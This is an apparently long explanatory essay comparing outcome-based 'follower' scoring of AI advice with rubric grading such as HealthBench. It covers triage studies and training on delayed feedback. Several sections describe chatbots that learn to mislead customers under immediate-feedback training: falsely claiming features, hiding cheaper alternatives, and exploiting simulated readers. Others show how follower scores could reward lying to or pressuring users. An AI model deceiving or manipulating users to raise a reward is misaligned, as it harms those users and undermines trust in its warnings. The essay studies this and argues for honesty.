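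The researchers then gave six models the original 60 cases, and the results for emergencies pointed the other way:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 16.7% |
| Original | Free reply | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 20.8% |
| Patient's own style | Free reply | 50.0% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural conversation improves triage. They now argue that the measured error rate depends heavily on the format.

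The free replies to the patient-style cases typically told people to be seen the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if a test result was high or they couldn't get one. The scale has no level for "today", so the judge models recorded this as "within 24–48 hours". For a follower score, an evaluator should treat same-day care as a separate action, because waiting two days can have very different consequences from waiting a few hours.

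The researchers also had a physician label 24 of the free replies, chosen to include many difficult ones. The physician's labels often differed from those of the judge models. For 15 disputed replies, the researchers then asked the physician separately what the reply recommended and what care would have been appropriate. The physician agreed with at least one judge model about what the reply recommended in all 15 cases, but agreed with the original study's answer about the appropriate care in only 6. Much of the apparent disagreement about what the replies meant was therefore about which care was appropriate.

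This physician also doubted that the emergency department was the only reasonable choice for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences. Three physicians in the original study had agreed closely on the right levels of care, with a kappa of 0.90. But all three had co-written the study, and they worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. The one physician's dissent makes the asthma result less clear-cut, though it doesn't prove the other three wrong.

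Ramaswamy and colleagues provide good evidence that ChatGPT Health repeatedly recommended less urgent care for this asthma case than their guidelines called for, but only weak evidence that it misses half of all emergencies.

OpenAI is right that a single forced choice isn't a normal conversation, but that doesn't show that the tool does better in normal conversations. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients would give the tool less complete information. The Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues supports this argument, while the Fitbit study suggests that a model can recover some of that information by asking good questions.

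The replication can't settle the matter either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health. The models they tested wrote new replies for each format, so both the advice and its scoring could have changed. The researchers propose a better test, in which the model can ask questions and the patient's answers come from a fixed script. Running that test on ChatGPT Health and asking ordinary readers what they would do next would address most of the objections.

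### Scoring with a spread of readings

When readers interpret a reply differently, the evaluator can keep all of their readings instead of only the most common one. Suppose that in an emergency, waiting scores −100 and going to hospital scores 0. If 70% of readers take a reply to mean "wait" and the rest take it to mean "go", the majority reading gives a score of −100. Weighting each reading by its share of readers gives 0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × 0 = −70.

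The difference becomes important when someone tries to improve the reply:

| Readers who take it to mean "wait" | Majority label | Full spread |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −100 | −70 |
| 55% | −100 | −55 |
| 45% | 0 | −45 |
| 10% | 0 | −10 |

If the score uses the majority label, a rewrite that lowers the share of readers who would wait from 70% to 55% doesn't change the score, while one that lowers it from 55% to 45% raises the score by the full 100 units. The reply then gets a perfect score even though 45% of its readers would still wait.

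Some raters will think a reply could mean either of two things. Linzmayer and colleagues handled similar ratings from physicians by counting each one as half a vote for each of the two levels. If one rater says "wait", one says "go" and one says "either", then "wait" and "go" each get 50% of the vote.

However, people don't always do what they think the advice says. If a fifth of the people who understand "go" stay at home anyway, only 24% of readers go to hospital, and the score falls from −70 to −76. The evaluator should therefore ask people what they would do as well as what they think the reply says.

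Disagreement about what the patient needs requires a different approach. Suppose three of five physicians say the patient should go to hospital and two say the patient can safely wait. If the three are right, waiting scores −100 and going scores 0. If the two are right, waiting scores 0 and going scores −5. If 70% of readers wait and the rest go, the reply scores −70 in the first case and −1.5 in the second.

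Weighting these scores by the physicians' votes gives −42.6, but a three-to-two vote doesn't mean there is a 60% chance that the patient needs hospital care. If the physicians can estimate that chance directly, the evaluator should use their estimate. Otherwise, publishing both scores is more honest.

### How many raters to use, and who they should be

Scoring a single reply accurately takes many raters. If 70% of all readers would take a reply to mean "wait", most of a five-person panel will still take it to mean "go" about one time in six. With 5 raters, the margin of error on the share who say "wait" is about 40 percentage points. It falls to about 20 points with 20 raters and 9 points with 100.

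For a fixed number of ratings, collecting more replies gives a more precise estimate of a model's average score than adding raters per reply. Suppose the true scores of replies have a standard deviation of 30 units, and individual ratings of the same reply have a standard deviation of 35. With 600 ratings, the margin of error is about 8 units for 60 replies with ten raters each, but only 5 for 200 replies with three raters each. Using one rater per reply would reduce it further, but then disagreement couldn't be measured. A reasonable compromise is three raters for every reply and at least 20 for a random sample of about 50 replies.

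The best raters depend on the question:

- To find out how people will read a reply, ask people like the model's users. Experts may notice a warning that others miss, or fill in a step that the reply leaves out.
- To find out what the patient needs, ask experts, preferably from more than one specialty. Linzmayer and colleagues note that their emergency physicians may have different thresholds from other doctors.
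- To value the consequences, ask experts how likely each harm is, and ask patients how much it would matter to them.

Raters who interpret a reply shouldn't know the correct answer or which model wrote the reply. Someone who knows that the patient had a heart attack may find a warning in a vague sentence, or blame the reply for not being clearer. If the same raters also judge whether the advice is medically sound, they should record what the reply says before they consider what the patient needs.

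### When two models are too close to call

In AcuityBench, the four models that best conveyed the right urgency in their free replies scored between 76.7% and 78.0%. With 527 cases, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 1.3 percentage points.

The mapping adds further uncertainty. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed the answer instructions from the original prompts, one judge model marked 78.9% of the free replies as correct, and the other marked 82.2% of the same replies as correct. The 3.3-point gap came entirely from the judges, so an evaluator shouldn't trust a smaller difference between two models unless both judges find it.

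Even random mistakes in the mapping can hide a real difference. If an extractor chooses between "wait" and "go" and gets 20% of replies wrong at random, a true gap of 10 percentage points between two models shrinks to 6 on average. Collecting more replies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't restore the missing 4 points.

The problem is worse if the extractor classifies some models' advice more reliably than others'. Reis and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify referral advice and compared its labels with those of two doctors. The average weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.707 for DeepSeek-V3's replies but 0.415 for Grok-3's. The doctors agreed with each other about equally well on both, with kappas of 0.756 and 0.714, so the lower agreement on Grok-3 probably came from GPT-4o's labels. These estimates are rough, with only 60 replies per model, but they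 show why an evaluator should check the extractor separately on each model.

To decide whether a lead is real, the evaluator should have a second extractor map the same replies and have people map at least a sample of them. The evaluator can then recalculate the difference many times, using a random selection of cases and raters each time. If the leader often changes, or the lead depends on which extractor mapped the replies, the result is a tie.

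## How follower scoring compares with rubric grading

Rubric grading doesn't need the mapping, because a grader checks only the text of a reply. OpenAI built two benchmarks of medical advice this way, HealthBench in May 2025 and HealthBench Professional in 2026.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for them, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply shouldn't do. The model replies to the user's last message, and a judge model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets. As HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains, the score is the points earned divided by the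 maximum possible:

R(t) = Σₖ wₖ · mₖ(t) / W

Here wₖ is the number of points for criterion k, mₖ(t) is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not, and W is the sum of the positive points. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a similar weighted sum as the general form of a rubric score. The rubric score has no term corresponding to P(a | t) in the follower score.

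OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading by comparing its decisions with physicians' on the same replies. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that it scored 0.709 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. *Health-SCORE* (2026) repeated a HealthBench evaluation with OpenAI's o3 as the judge and reached the same conclusions.

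But physicians don't agree very closely. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of their decisions and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement of roughly 78% therefore gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

The physicians disagreed more often over emergency referrals (25.8%) than over hedging (19.2%). The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer cases would therefore reduce disagreement only slightly, since missing information explained about 3% of the variation.

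### HealthBench Professional and current scores

HealthBench Professional tests replies to clinicians instead of the general public. It has 525 conversations but only 1,135 criteria, about two per conversation. About a third of the conversations come from physicians who were trying to expose models' weaknesses, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's Physician Leadership.

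When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The rubric score doesn't show whether the physicians gave worse answers or left out things that a fellow clinician wouldn't need.

HealthBench is no longer much use for comparing the best models. In 2025, OpenAI reported scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3. By November 2026, *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, had tested eight newer models on HealthBench and dropped it because it did not distinguish them well enough.

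They kept HealthBench Professional, where models still have plenty of room to improve. Among ten leading models, the median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients but only 55.5 for clinical decisions. GPT-6 Astra, which led in most categories, scored 82.0 and 63.6. Scores for safety and ethics ranged from 21.0 to 62.5.

Scores also depend on how physicians worded the criteria. Some criteria ask for "at least one of the following", so a reply that does one thing on the list gets the same points as a reply that does them all. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split these criteria into separate items that shared the original points, then regraded the same replies. Scores on the affected conversations fell by up to 15.9 points. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, so comparisons between models seem more reliable than the exact scores.

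### Grading two replies both ways

Suppose someone says they get headaches at home that go away when they leave, and asks which painkiller to take. They also mention that their boiler has started making a noise. Carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that a faulty boiler can give off, could be causing the headaches.

A thorough reply begins with painkillers, then discusses stress, dehydration and screen time. It then explains why headaches that stop outdoors are a warning sign, and recommends a carbon monoxide alarm. The advice to leave the flat immediately and call the gas emergency service appears only in the last paragraph.

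A blunt reply says: "You have carbon monoxide poisoning. Leave now and call the gas emergency service from outside."

Here is an invented rubric in the style of HealthBench:

| Criterion | Points | Thorough reply | Blunt reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to leave the flat now | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions carbon monoxide | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the user to call the gas emergency service | 6 | Yes | Yes |
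| Lists symptoms that need an ambulance | 5 | No | No |
| Explains why headaches that stop outdoors are a warning sign | 4 | Yes | No |
| Mentions other possible causes | 3 | Yes | No |
| Recommends a carbon monoxide alarm | 3 | Yes | No |
| Answers the question about painkillers | 2 | Yes | No |
| States an unconfirmed diagnosis as fact | −5 | No | Yes |
| Total out of 40 | | 35 (88%) | 18 (45%) |

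For the follower score, suppose the chance of a leak is 20%. Staying the night does 100 units of harm if there is a leak and none if there isn't, so its expected value is −20. Leaving causes 2 units of inconvenience either way. Half of readers leave after the thorough reply, because many take a painkiller and stop reading, while 95% leave after the blunt one.

| | Rubric score | Share who leave | Follower score with no baseline | Against the do-nothing baseline (−20) |
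|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough reply | 88% | 50% | −11.0 | +9.0 |
| Blunt reply | 45% | 95% | −2.9 | +17.1 |

The rubric doesn't account for the thorough reply burying its most important instruction. Giving that instruction more points wouldn't help, because both replies contain it. The physicians could add a criterion such as "opens by telling the user to leave", but it would need to be worth more than 17 points for the blunt reply to score higher, and HealthBench allows at most 10 per criterion.

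The follower score doesn't reflect that the blunt reply presents a 20% possibility as a certainty. It also doesn't penalize the reply for failing to explain the danger, because it counts only tonight's decision.

A third reply avoids both faults. It opens with "Leave now", says that carbon monoxide is a real possibility, explains why in one sentence, and tells the reader to call the gas emergency service. It earns 27 points on the rubric, or 68%. If 93% of readers leave, its follower score is −3.3, nearly as good as the blunt reply's. If the rubric had another ten-point criterion for opening with the instruction to leave, the third reply would also beat the thorough reply on the rubric, by 74% to 70%.

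### What rubrics do better

Once physicians have written a rubric's criteria, a judge model can use them to grade any number of new replies. Follower scoring with just 20 real readers per reply would take 100,000 readings to test one model on all 5,000 HealthBench conversations, and another 100,000 for each new model.

Rubric grading still needs experts to write the criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared scores from model-written rubrics with scores from human-written ones and found correlations of only 0.33 to 0.55.

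Rubric scores also show developers what to fix. A model that loses points for errors in medical calculations needs different training from one that fails to ask about symptoms. A low follower score could come from either fault, or from a good recommendation that readers ignored.

Rubrics can also give credit for things that matter even if they don't change what the reader does. A patient may want to understand a diagnosis that has no treatment, and a reply that explains it honestly and kindly is better than one that doesn't. An evaluator could try to include this benefit in a follower score, but writing a rubric criterion for it is easier than putting a value on it.

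Judge models are less reliable at grading how a reply delivers facts than at grading the facts themselves. *HelpBench* (2026), which tests advice about privacy, safety and security, has separate criteria for each. The judge model's scores correlated with the researchers' scores at 0.96 on facts and 0.78 on delivery.

### What follower scores do better

Follower scores weight mistakes by the harm they cause, whereas in a HealthBench rubric, points for minor details can make up for a dangerous omission. If the thorough reply left out the instructions to leave and to call the gas emergency service, it would still score 48% on the rubric, slightly more than the blunt reply. If only 20% of readers then left, its follower score would be −16.4, hardly better than no advice.

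Rubric authors can reduce this problem. *ClinConsensus* sets thresholds that a reply must reach, so extra points elsewhere can't make up for a serious gap. Wu and colleagues' medical benchmark goes further because it is in effect a rubric of actions, each weighted by the harm it does.

Someone has to choose the weights in a rubric. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians gave no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that many rubrics don't settle conflicts between criteria. If one travel plan is cheaper and another is more convenient, a rubric that lists both qualities without weights doesn't determine which plan is better. A judge model may pick the same plan as a human, but the rubric doesn't justify the choice.

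A follower score also requires value judgements, such as how bad a night away from home is compared with being poisoned. But people can question these judgements more easily than they can question whether explaining a warning sign deserves 4 points or 6.

Follower scoring can also reveal faults that nobody thought to put in a rubric. If half the readers stay in the flat, the evaluator knows that something is wrong with the reply before knowing what it is. Rubric writers have to anticipate each fault, and adding criteria doesn't guarantee that they will. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether rubrics could tell original medical replies from versions in which models had inserted false statements. With HealthBench, longer rubrics did better at first, but the improvement levelled off.

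Real readers may not notice false claims. Follower scoring catches a false claim only if the claim changes what readers do or the evaluator checks the facts separately.

### Deceiving people for their own good

The most serious objection to follower scoring is that it can reward a model for lying to users or pressuring them. The blunt reply, like the false heart-attack warning in the chest-pain example, gets the best follower score even though it is probably false. Users would have good reason to object to a model that deceived them whenever it calculated that a lie would help.

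One response is to count deception as a harm, which works when the evaluator can measure the lie's consequences. Since 80% of these flats have no leak, most readers of the blunt reply will learn that it was wrong. Suppose this makes them 25 percentage points less likely than readers of the honest reply to obey the next urgent warning. If the next danger has the same stakes, each reader who faces one loses an average of 3.6 units. The lie originally gained 0.36 units, so it does more harm than good if over 10% of readers later face such a danger.

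But this argument gives no reason to avoid a lie that nobody will discover. The evaluator could add a fixed penalty for every lie, say 0.5 units, and the honest reply would then score better. If the stakes were ten times higher, though, the lie would gain 3.6 units and outweigh the penalty. A model trained on such a score would learn to tell the truth except in emergencies, when people most need to trust it.

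The evaluator can avoid this problem by first rejecting any reply that states something false or hides relevant facts to steer the reader, then comparing the follower scores of the rest. The drawback in the example is that about four in every 1,000 readers would stay in a flat with a leak after the honest reply but would have left after the lie.

Honesty is still the better rule for advice from AI models. A model that lies whenever it expects a lie to help relies on its own estimates of the danger and of how people will react, and either could be wrong. People who know it does this also have less reason to believe its true warnings.

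The requirement needs careful wording, because all advice emphasises some facts over others. "Leave now, because this could kill you" is frightening but true, and it gives the reader a good reason to act. Checking honesty is also a form of rubric grading, so it has the same weaknesses, including that the grader can miss false claims.

Follower scoring can also reward replies that don't respect the user's choice. Suppose an 84-year-old man asks about an operation that would probably give him another year of life but require three months in hospital. He understands this and would rather stay at home. If the evaluator values only years of life, a reply that frightens him into having the operation scores well.

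The evaluator can partly fix this by scoring the outcome by the man's own values. Pressuring him would then lower the score. But a model could still manipulate him into a choice that fits his values, so the evaluator also needs a rule about how the model persuades people.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) uses judge models to rate each reply on a scale that runs from bypassing the person's agency, or accepting unsupported claims, to supporting the person's own reflective choice. A separate scale measures whether the reply is comforting or challenging, so a comforting reply can rate low on agency and a challenging one can rate high. Both scales describe the text rather than its effect on the reader, so they could complement a follower score.

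### A rubric that asks what a follower would achieve

Some evaluators keep the rubric but ask graders to think about someone acting on the advice. Ariel and Laban (2026) do this in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* to study replies that offer comfort instead of help. For example, someone who has lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A reply that says "You're not alone" and suggests talking to friends may be kind, but it doesn't tell them to apply for unemployment benefit.

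Ariel and Laban wrote 230 such scenarios and collected 4,134 replies from 18 models. Among other things, they graded whether "a user who followed this response" would make meaningful progress towards the stated goal:

- 0: The reply ignores the goal, and the user would have to ask again.
- 1: The reply acknowledges the goal but gives the user nothing useful to do.
- 2: The user would make some progress but run into gaps or avoidable mistakes.
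- 3: The user could act on the reply without further help.

The main results come from a different test, which checks whether a reply offers comfort in place of substance. Graders ignore every purely supportive sentence and judge what remains. In scenarios where the user needed practical help, failure rates ranged from 0% to 37.7% across models. GPT-4o failed 17.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4 never failed.

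Models also made the opposite mistake. When users wanted only emotional support, up to 41.9% of a model's replies offered solutions instead. DeepSeek-V3 failed 22.9% of these scenarios, though it never failed the first kind.

Two outside raters agreed closely on progress towards the goal, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. The average of two judge models' grades agreed less closely with the raters' average, at 0.59. Ariel and Laban therefore recommend using judge models only for screening, so this method loses some of the usual cost advantage of rubrics.

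The method also differs from follower scoring in that it assumes a literal follower who finds and uses all the advice. It would probably give the thorough reply about carbon monoxide full marks for progress, even though half the reply's readers stay in the flat.

Second, progress towards a goal isn't always good for the user. In one scenario, someone with $12,000 of credit card debt at 24% interest asks which cryptocurrencies to buy. A reply that recommends some coins and plays down the debt gets 2 out of 3 for progress. But every $1,000 the user invests instead of repaying debt costs $240 a year in interest, so the coins would have to gain 24% a year to break even. The benchmark gives the reply a low grade on a separate scale for dealing with the obstacle, but it doesn't combine the two grades into an estimate of whether the user would be better off.

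### Asking raters to predict what will help

Evaluators can also show people several replies and ask which would help most in the long run. In the first study in *When AI Gives Advice*, 161 people with experience in jobs such as teaching and coaching compared replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline. For each post, they saw two popular Reddit comments and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

They ranked the replies once by overall quality, then again after imagining that the person would "follow this advice consistently over the next few months". In the second ranking, the models' lead over the Reddit comments grew. GPT-4o moved ahead of GPT-5, though the difference between those two wasn't statistically significant.

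In a second study, 49 raters compared edited versions of the advice. Reddit comments that a model had edited came first for overall quality, but edited GPT-4o replies came first for long-term benefit.

The long-term question is ambiguous, which makes the results harder to interpret. Raters had to imagine that the person follows the advice consistently, but also consider motivation and whether the person would stick to it. One rater might therefore prefer an ambitious plan that works if someone follows it, while another might prefer an easier plan that more people would finish. An evaluator could avoid this by asking separately how likely people are to follow the advice and how much it would help if they did.

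Kumar and colleagues asked 159 people with advice-giving experience to rank replies by what the person seeking advice would want now and by what would help them more in the longer term. One model had extra training to vary its approach and improve its advice. Raters ranked it above the original model 49.5% of the time for immediate preference and 56.3% of the time for longer-term help. Asking only about immediate preference would therefore have missed the longer-term benefit that raters expected.

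But the raters also thought the retrained model's replies were potentially more harmful, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, whereas the judge models had predicted less harm. The study didn't follow anyone who received the advice, so it doesn't show which group was right.

Research on health campaigns and other persuasive messages suggests that such predictions are somewhat informative. A meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. However, attitudes can differ from behaviour, and the messages came from people rather than AI models. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* describes a continuing debate about whether such ratings show how well a message works.

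The Kenyan clinic trial by Agweyu and colleagues gives another reason for caution, since better-rated treatment plans didn't clearly improve patients' results.

### Do rubric scores predict outcomes for users?

If replies with higher rubric scores reliably led to better outcomes, most evaluators could use rubrics and skip the harder work of follower scoring. *APeB* (2026) tested a similar idea with AI agents and found that models that succeeded more often at a personalised task also had higher rubric scores. But it measured the agents' own success, so the result doesn't show whether a rubric can predict what people do with advice.

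A strong correlation between models' average rubric scores and their users' outcomes wouldn't show that the rubric scores individual replies correctly. More capable models may write replies that meet more criteria and also give better recommendations. The rubric could then rank the models correctly but still give a higher score to the worse reply to a particular question, as it does in the carbon monoxide example.

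A better test would compare different replies to the same question. Researchers could start with the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, which has 1,800 responses from people who used a model and the right level of care for each scenario. Graders could score the model's side of each conversation against a rubric without knowing what the participant chose. Researchers could then check, within each scenario, whether participants were more likely to choose the right level of care when the model's side scored higher.

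## Training models on the outcomes of their advice

A developer can also use a follower score to train a model, by rewarding replies that lead to good outcomes. A flaw that would make some grades wrong in an evaluation is more serious in training, because the model keeps changing its replies in whatever way raises the score, and so learns to mislead if misleading replies score well.

Developers already train many chatbots on people's opinions of their replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. They usually compare the replies right after reading them, before anyone has acted on the advice.

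### Showing the customer what they bought

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), which Liang and colleagues introduced in January 2025, delays the feedback until after the outcome. Their main test is a simulated shop with three products. Each customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a TV, and many want the cheapest product that meets it. The chatbot has a list of each product's features, some marked as unspecified. Customers can't see the list, so they have to ask the chatbot.

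The feedback comes from a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, playing the customer:

1. The customer questions the chatbot about the products.
2. The customer buys one of them or leaves without buying.
3. The simulation shows the customer whether the product meets the requirement.
4. After visiting two such shops, the customer says which chatbot gave better service.
5. Training makes the chatbot's replies more like the preferred ones.

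Ordinary feedback skips step 3, so the customer judges the service while still believing whatever the chatbot said.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

The foresight value of a conversation is how well the user expects things to turn out, given what they now believe. The hindsight value is how well things should turn out given the facts, or the best available estimate of them. In symbols:

Foresight value = Σₛ b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

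Hindsight value = Σₛ P(s) · EU(s, z)

Here z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and s is a possible state of the world, such as "this TV has 8K". EU(s, z) is the expected utility of what a user in that state of mind does next if s is true. The formulas differ only in where the probabilities come from. One uses b(s | z), the user's own belief, which the chatbot can change, while the other uses P(s), which comes from a world simulator that the chatbot should not be able to influence.

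Suppose a TV's resolution isn't listed, and 30% of such TVs have 8K. Buying a suitable TV is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0.

| Chatbot's reply | Customer's belief that it has 8K | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The resolution isn't listed, and 30% of TVs like this have 8K" | 30% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
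| "It has 8K" | 95% | Buys it | +0.9 | −0.4 |

Feedback based on foresight rewards the false claim because the claim makes the customer expect a good purchase. Feedback based on hindsight reverses the ranking. The false claim affects the hindsight value only by changing what the customer buys, so hindsight value is in effect a follower score with no baseline.

### What the theory assumes

The argument depends on the simulator being independent of the chatbot's reply. If the simulator's prompt included the conversation, the simulator might treat "It has 8K" as a fact and simulate a delighted customer. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out to prevent this. The simulator could still be wrong about the world, but its mistakes would not reward the chatbot for misleading anyone.

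An independent simulator's mistakes can still do harm. If it always overestimated how often extended warranties pay off, the chatbot would learn to recommend them without being deceptive. The simulated customer also has to read the reply, so the chatbot can still influence it. And because the customer remembers the conversation when giving feedback, the chatbot may still get some credit for being charming.

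The theory also covers how long to wait before asking for feedback. Suppose each later step counts for 10% less than the one before, and the reward at each step can vary by at most 1 unit. Immediate feedback could then miss a difference of up to 9 units between two replies, while feedback given after 50 steps could miss only about 0.05. The proof assumes that people who have seen the outcome judge it well, apart from random errors.

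### What happened in the simulated shop

To measure whether customers really benefited, Liang and colleagues used a simple rule for true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

If two TVs have 8K and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77. The rule treats all unsuitable purchases as equally bad, although an expensive mistake is usually worse than a cheap one.

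The researchers trained Llama 2 7B with two common methods. In PPO, the chatbot keeps writing new replies, and a separate model trained on the comparisons scores them. In DPO, the chatbot learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. With PPO and immediate feedback, simulated customers' ratings averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility averaged −0.71, so customers would have done much better by buying nothing. With DPO, true utility was −0.51. When customers saw the outcome before rating, true utility was 0.18 with either method.

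An average of 0.18 is only a little better than buying nothing, but the change in direction is large. PPO still reached 0.12 when the weaker Llama 2 7B replaced the 70B model as the simulator. The same pattern appeared with restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses, where immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered true utility.

The effects spread beyond the training task. Before training, Llama 3 8B scored 0.44 on the hallucination part of TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests. It scored 0.50 after hindsight training in the shop and 0.43 after ordinary training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reused chatbots that Liang and colleagues had trained on immediate feedback, and reported a systematic shift towards indifference to the truth.

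### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback, on 200 people recruited online. Each person shopped with one of the two chatbots in one of ten scenarios, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

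| | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. The difference in true utility, 0.59, has a margin of error of about 0.2 if each person counts as an independent result, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But there were only ten scenarios, so the size of the effect on other purchases is less certain. People who gave higher immediate ratings to the chatbot trained with hindsight also tended to get more utility, while the other chatbot's ratings had no significant relationship with utility.

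This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters when a chatbot can profit from overselling. It is weaker evidence about open-ended advice, because the models were small and are now old, customers had only four choices, and every purchase had a known right answer. Participants picked questions from a short menu and got prewritten replies, so they had no chance to describe their needs badly, as many people did in the Oxford medical trial. They were also only pretending to shop, and were paid $1.10 to take part.

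Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer separately by asking 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios. The simulation preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten and matched people's actions with 95% accuracy. That is encouraging for a task this simple, but a simulation that agreed with the majority 80% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about one time in nine. Simulated users have matched real users much less closely in medical conversations.

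### The customer can't punish what stays hidden

One failure shows how heavily the score for advice depends on what the customer sees after buying. A simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight claimed that the $950 one was the only suitable option. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable, so the purchase looked like a success.

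The true utility was 0.81, because a cheaper dishwasher would have done the job, but the customer never found that out. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight. They also tested full hindsight, which reveals everything about all the products. Real users rarely learn that much. Someone who follows advice to take a job, for example, seldom finds out how the other offer would have turned out, so a chatbot trained on feedback from real users could hide the alternatives without being penalized.

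A developer with a full list of products could avoid this by training directly on true utility, which already includes the price of the best alternative. Liang and colleagues used true utility only to test the chatbots. They still trained them on the customer's opinion, though one formed at a better moment.

### Rewarding text that helps a reader forecast

In an earlier project, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) considered training a model on the results of users' real decisions. They thought it too hard to trace what a user learned through to a decision and its consequences, so they rewarded replies for improving readers' forecasts instead.

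A model writes a paragraph on a topic, and a reader uses it to answer a related question by giving each possible answer a probability. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer:

R = log f(x, z)ᵧ

Here x is the question, z is the paragraph, y is the true answer and f is the reader's forecast. If the reader assigns the true answer a probability of 80%, the model's reward is −0.22. At 5%, the reward is −3.0.

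This reward is a proper scoring rule, so its average is highest when the forecast matches the real chances. Suppose there are two possible answers and the one the model favours is right 60% of the time. If the paragraph leads readers to put 60% on that answer, the average reward is −0.67. If a confident tone leads them to put 95% on it, the average falls to −1.23. Exaggeration therefore lowers the model's reward, whereas it raised the reward in the game by Sumers and colleagues, where only the listener's choice counted.

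Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. They first had it answer each prompt many times, and another model summarised the answers in one paragraph, expressing confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. Llama 2 7B learned to imitate these summaries. They then trained it on the reward, using small models to simulate the reader. One picked out the possible answers in a paragraph, and another gave them probabilities. A penalty kept Llama 2 7B close to its starting point to discourage it from exploiting the simulated reader.

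The resulting paragraphs contained statements such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". People who read these paragraphs made better calibrated forecasts than people who read text from a model trained for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were right at least as often. With simulated readers, the gains extended to science and biomedical questions, which weren't part of the training.

Calibrated beliefs are a good basis for decisions because they don't depend on one reader's goals. A cautious reader and a bold one can use the same 60% estimate and choose differently. But the reward scores only the forecast, not the decision that follows. In the chest-pain example, a reader who knows the correct risk of a heart attack may still stay at home. The readers in the study also ignored what they already knew, as instructed, and most of the confidence statements were easy to interpret, such as percentages.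 The study left open how people interpret vaguer phrases like "I'm fairly sure."

Some later work on calibration makes a model's stated confidence more accurate but doesn't train on what a reader does with it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to state its answer and its confidence, and rewards it for being both correct and well calibrated. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, rewarding correct answers alone encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain. The combined reward improved calibration, but errors on unfamiliar kinds of question often remained large, and models could still be highly confident in several contradictory answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead rewrites a reply so that its hedging phrases fit an estimate of how confident the model should be.

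### When the follower is an AI agent

If the follower is an AI model, a developer can run it with the advice and observe the outcome. Several recent projects train a small advisor to help an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as web search. The agent stays unchanged. No one needs to specify how advice translates into actions, because the agent acts on the advice directly.

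*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) rewarded advisors only for the results of the models they advised. On a test of US tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right on its own, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with the trained one. The same advisor raised the score of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test had only 25 cases, but the drop with the untrained advisor shows why it is important to compare results with and without advice.

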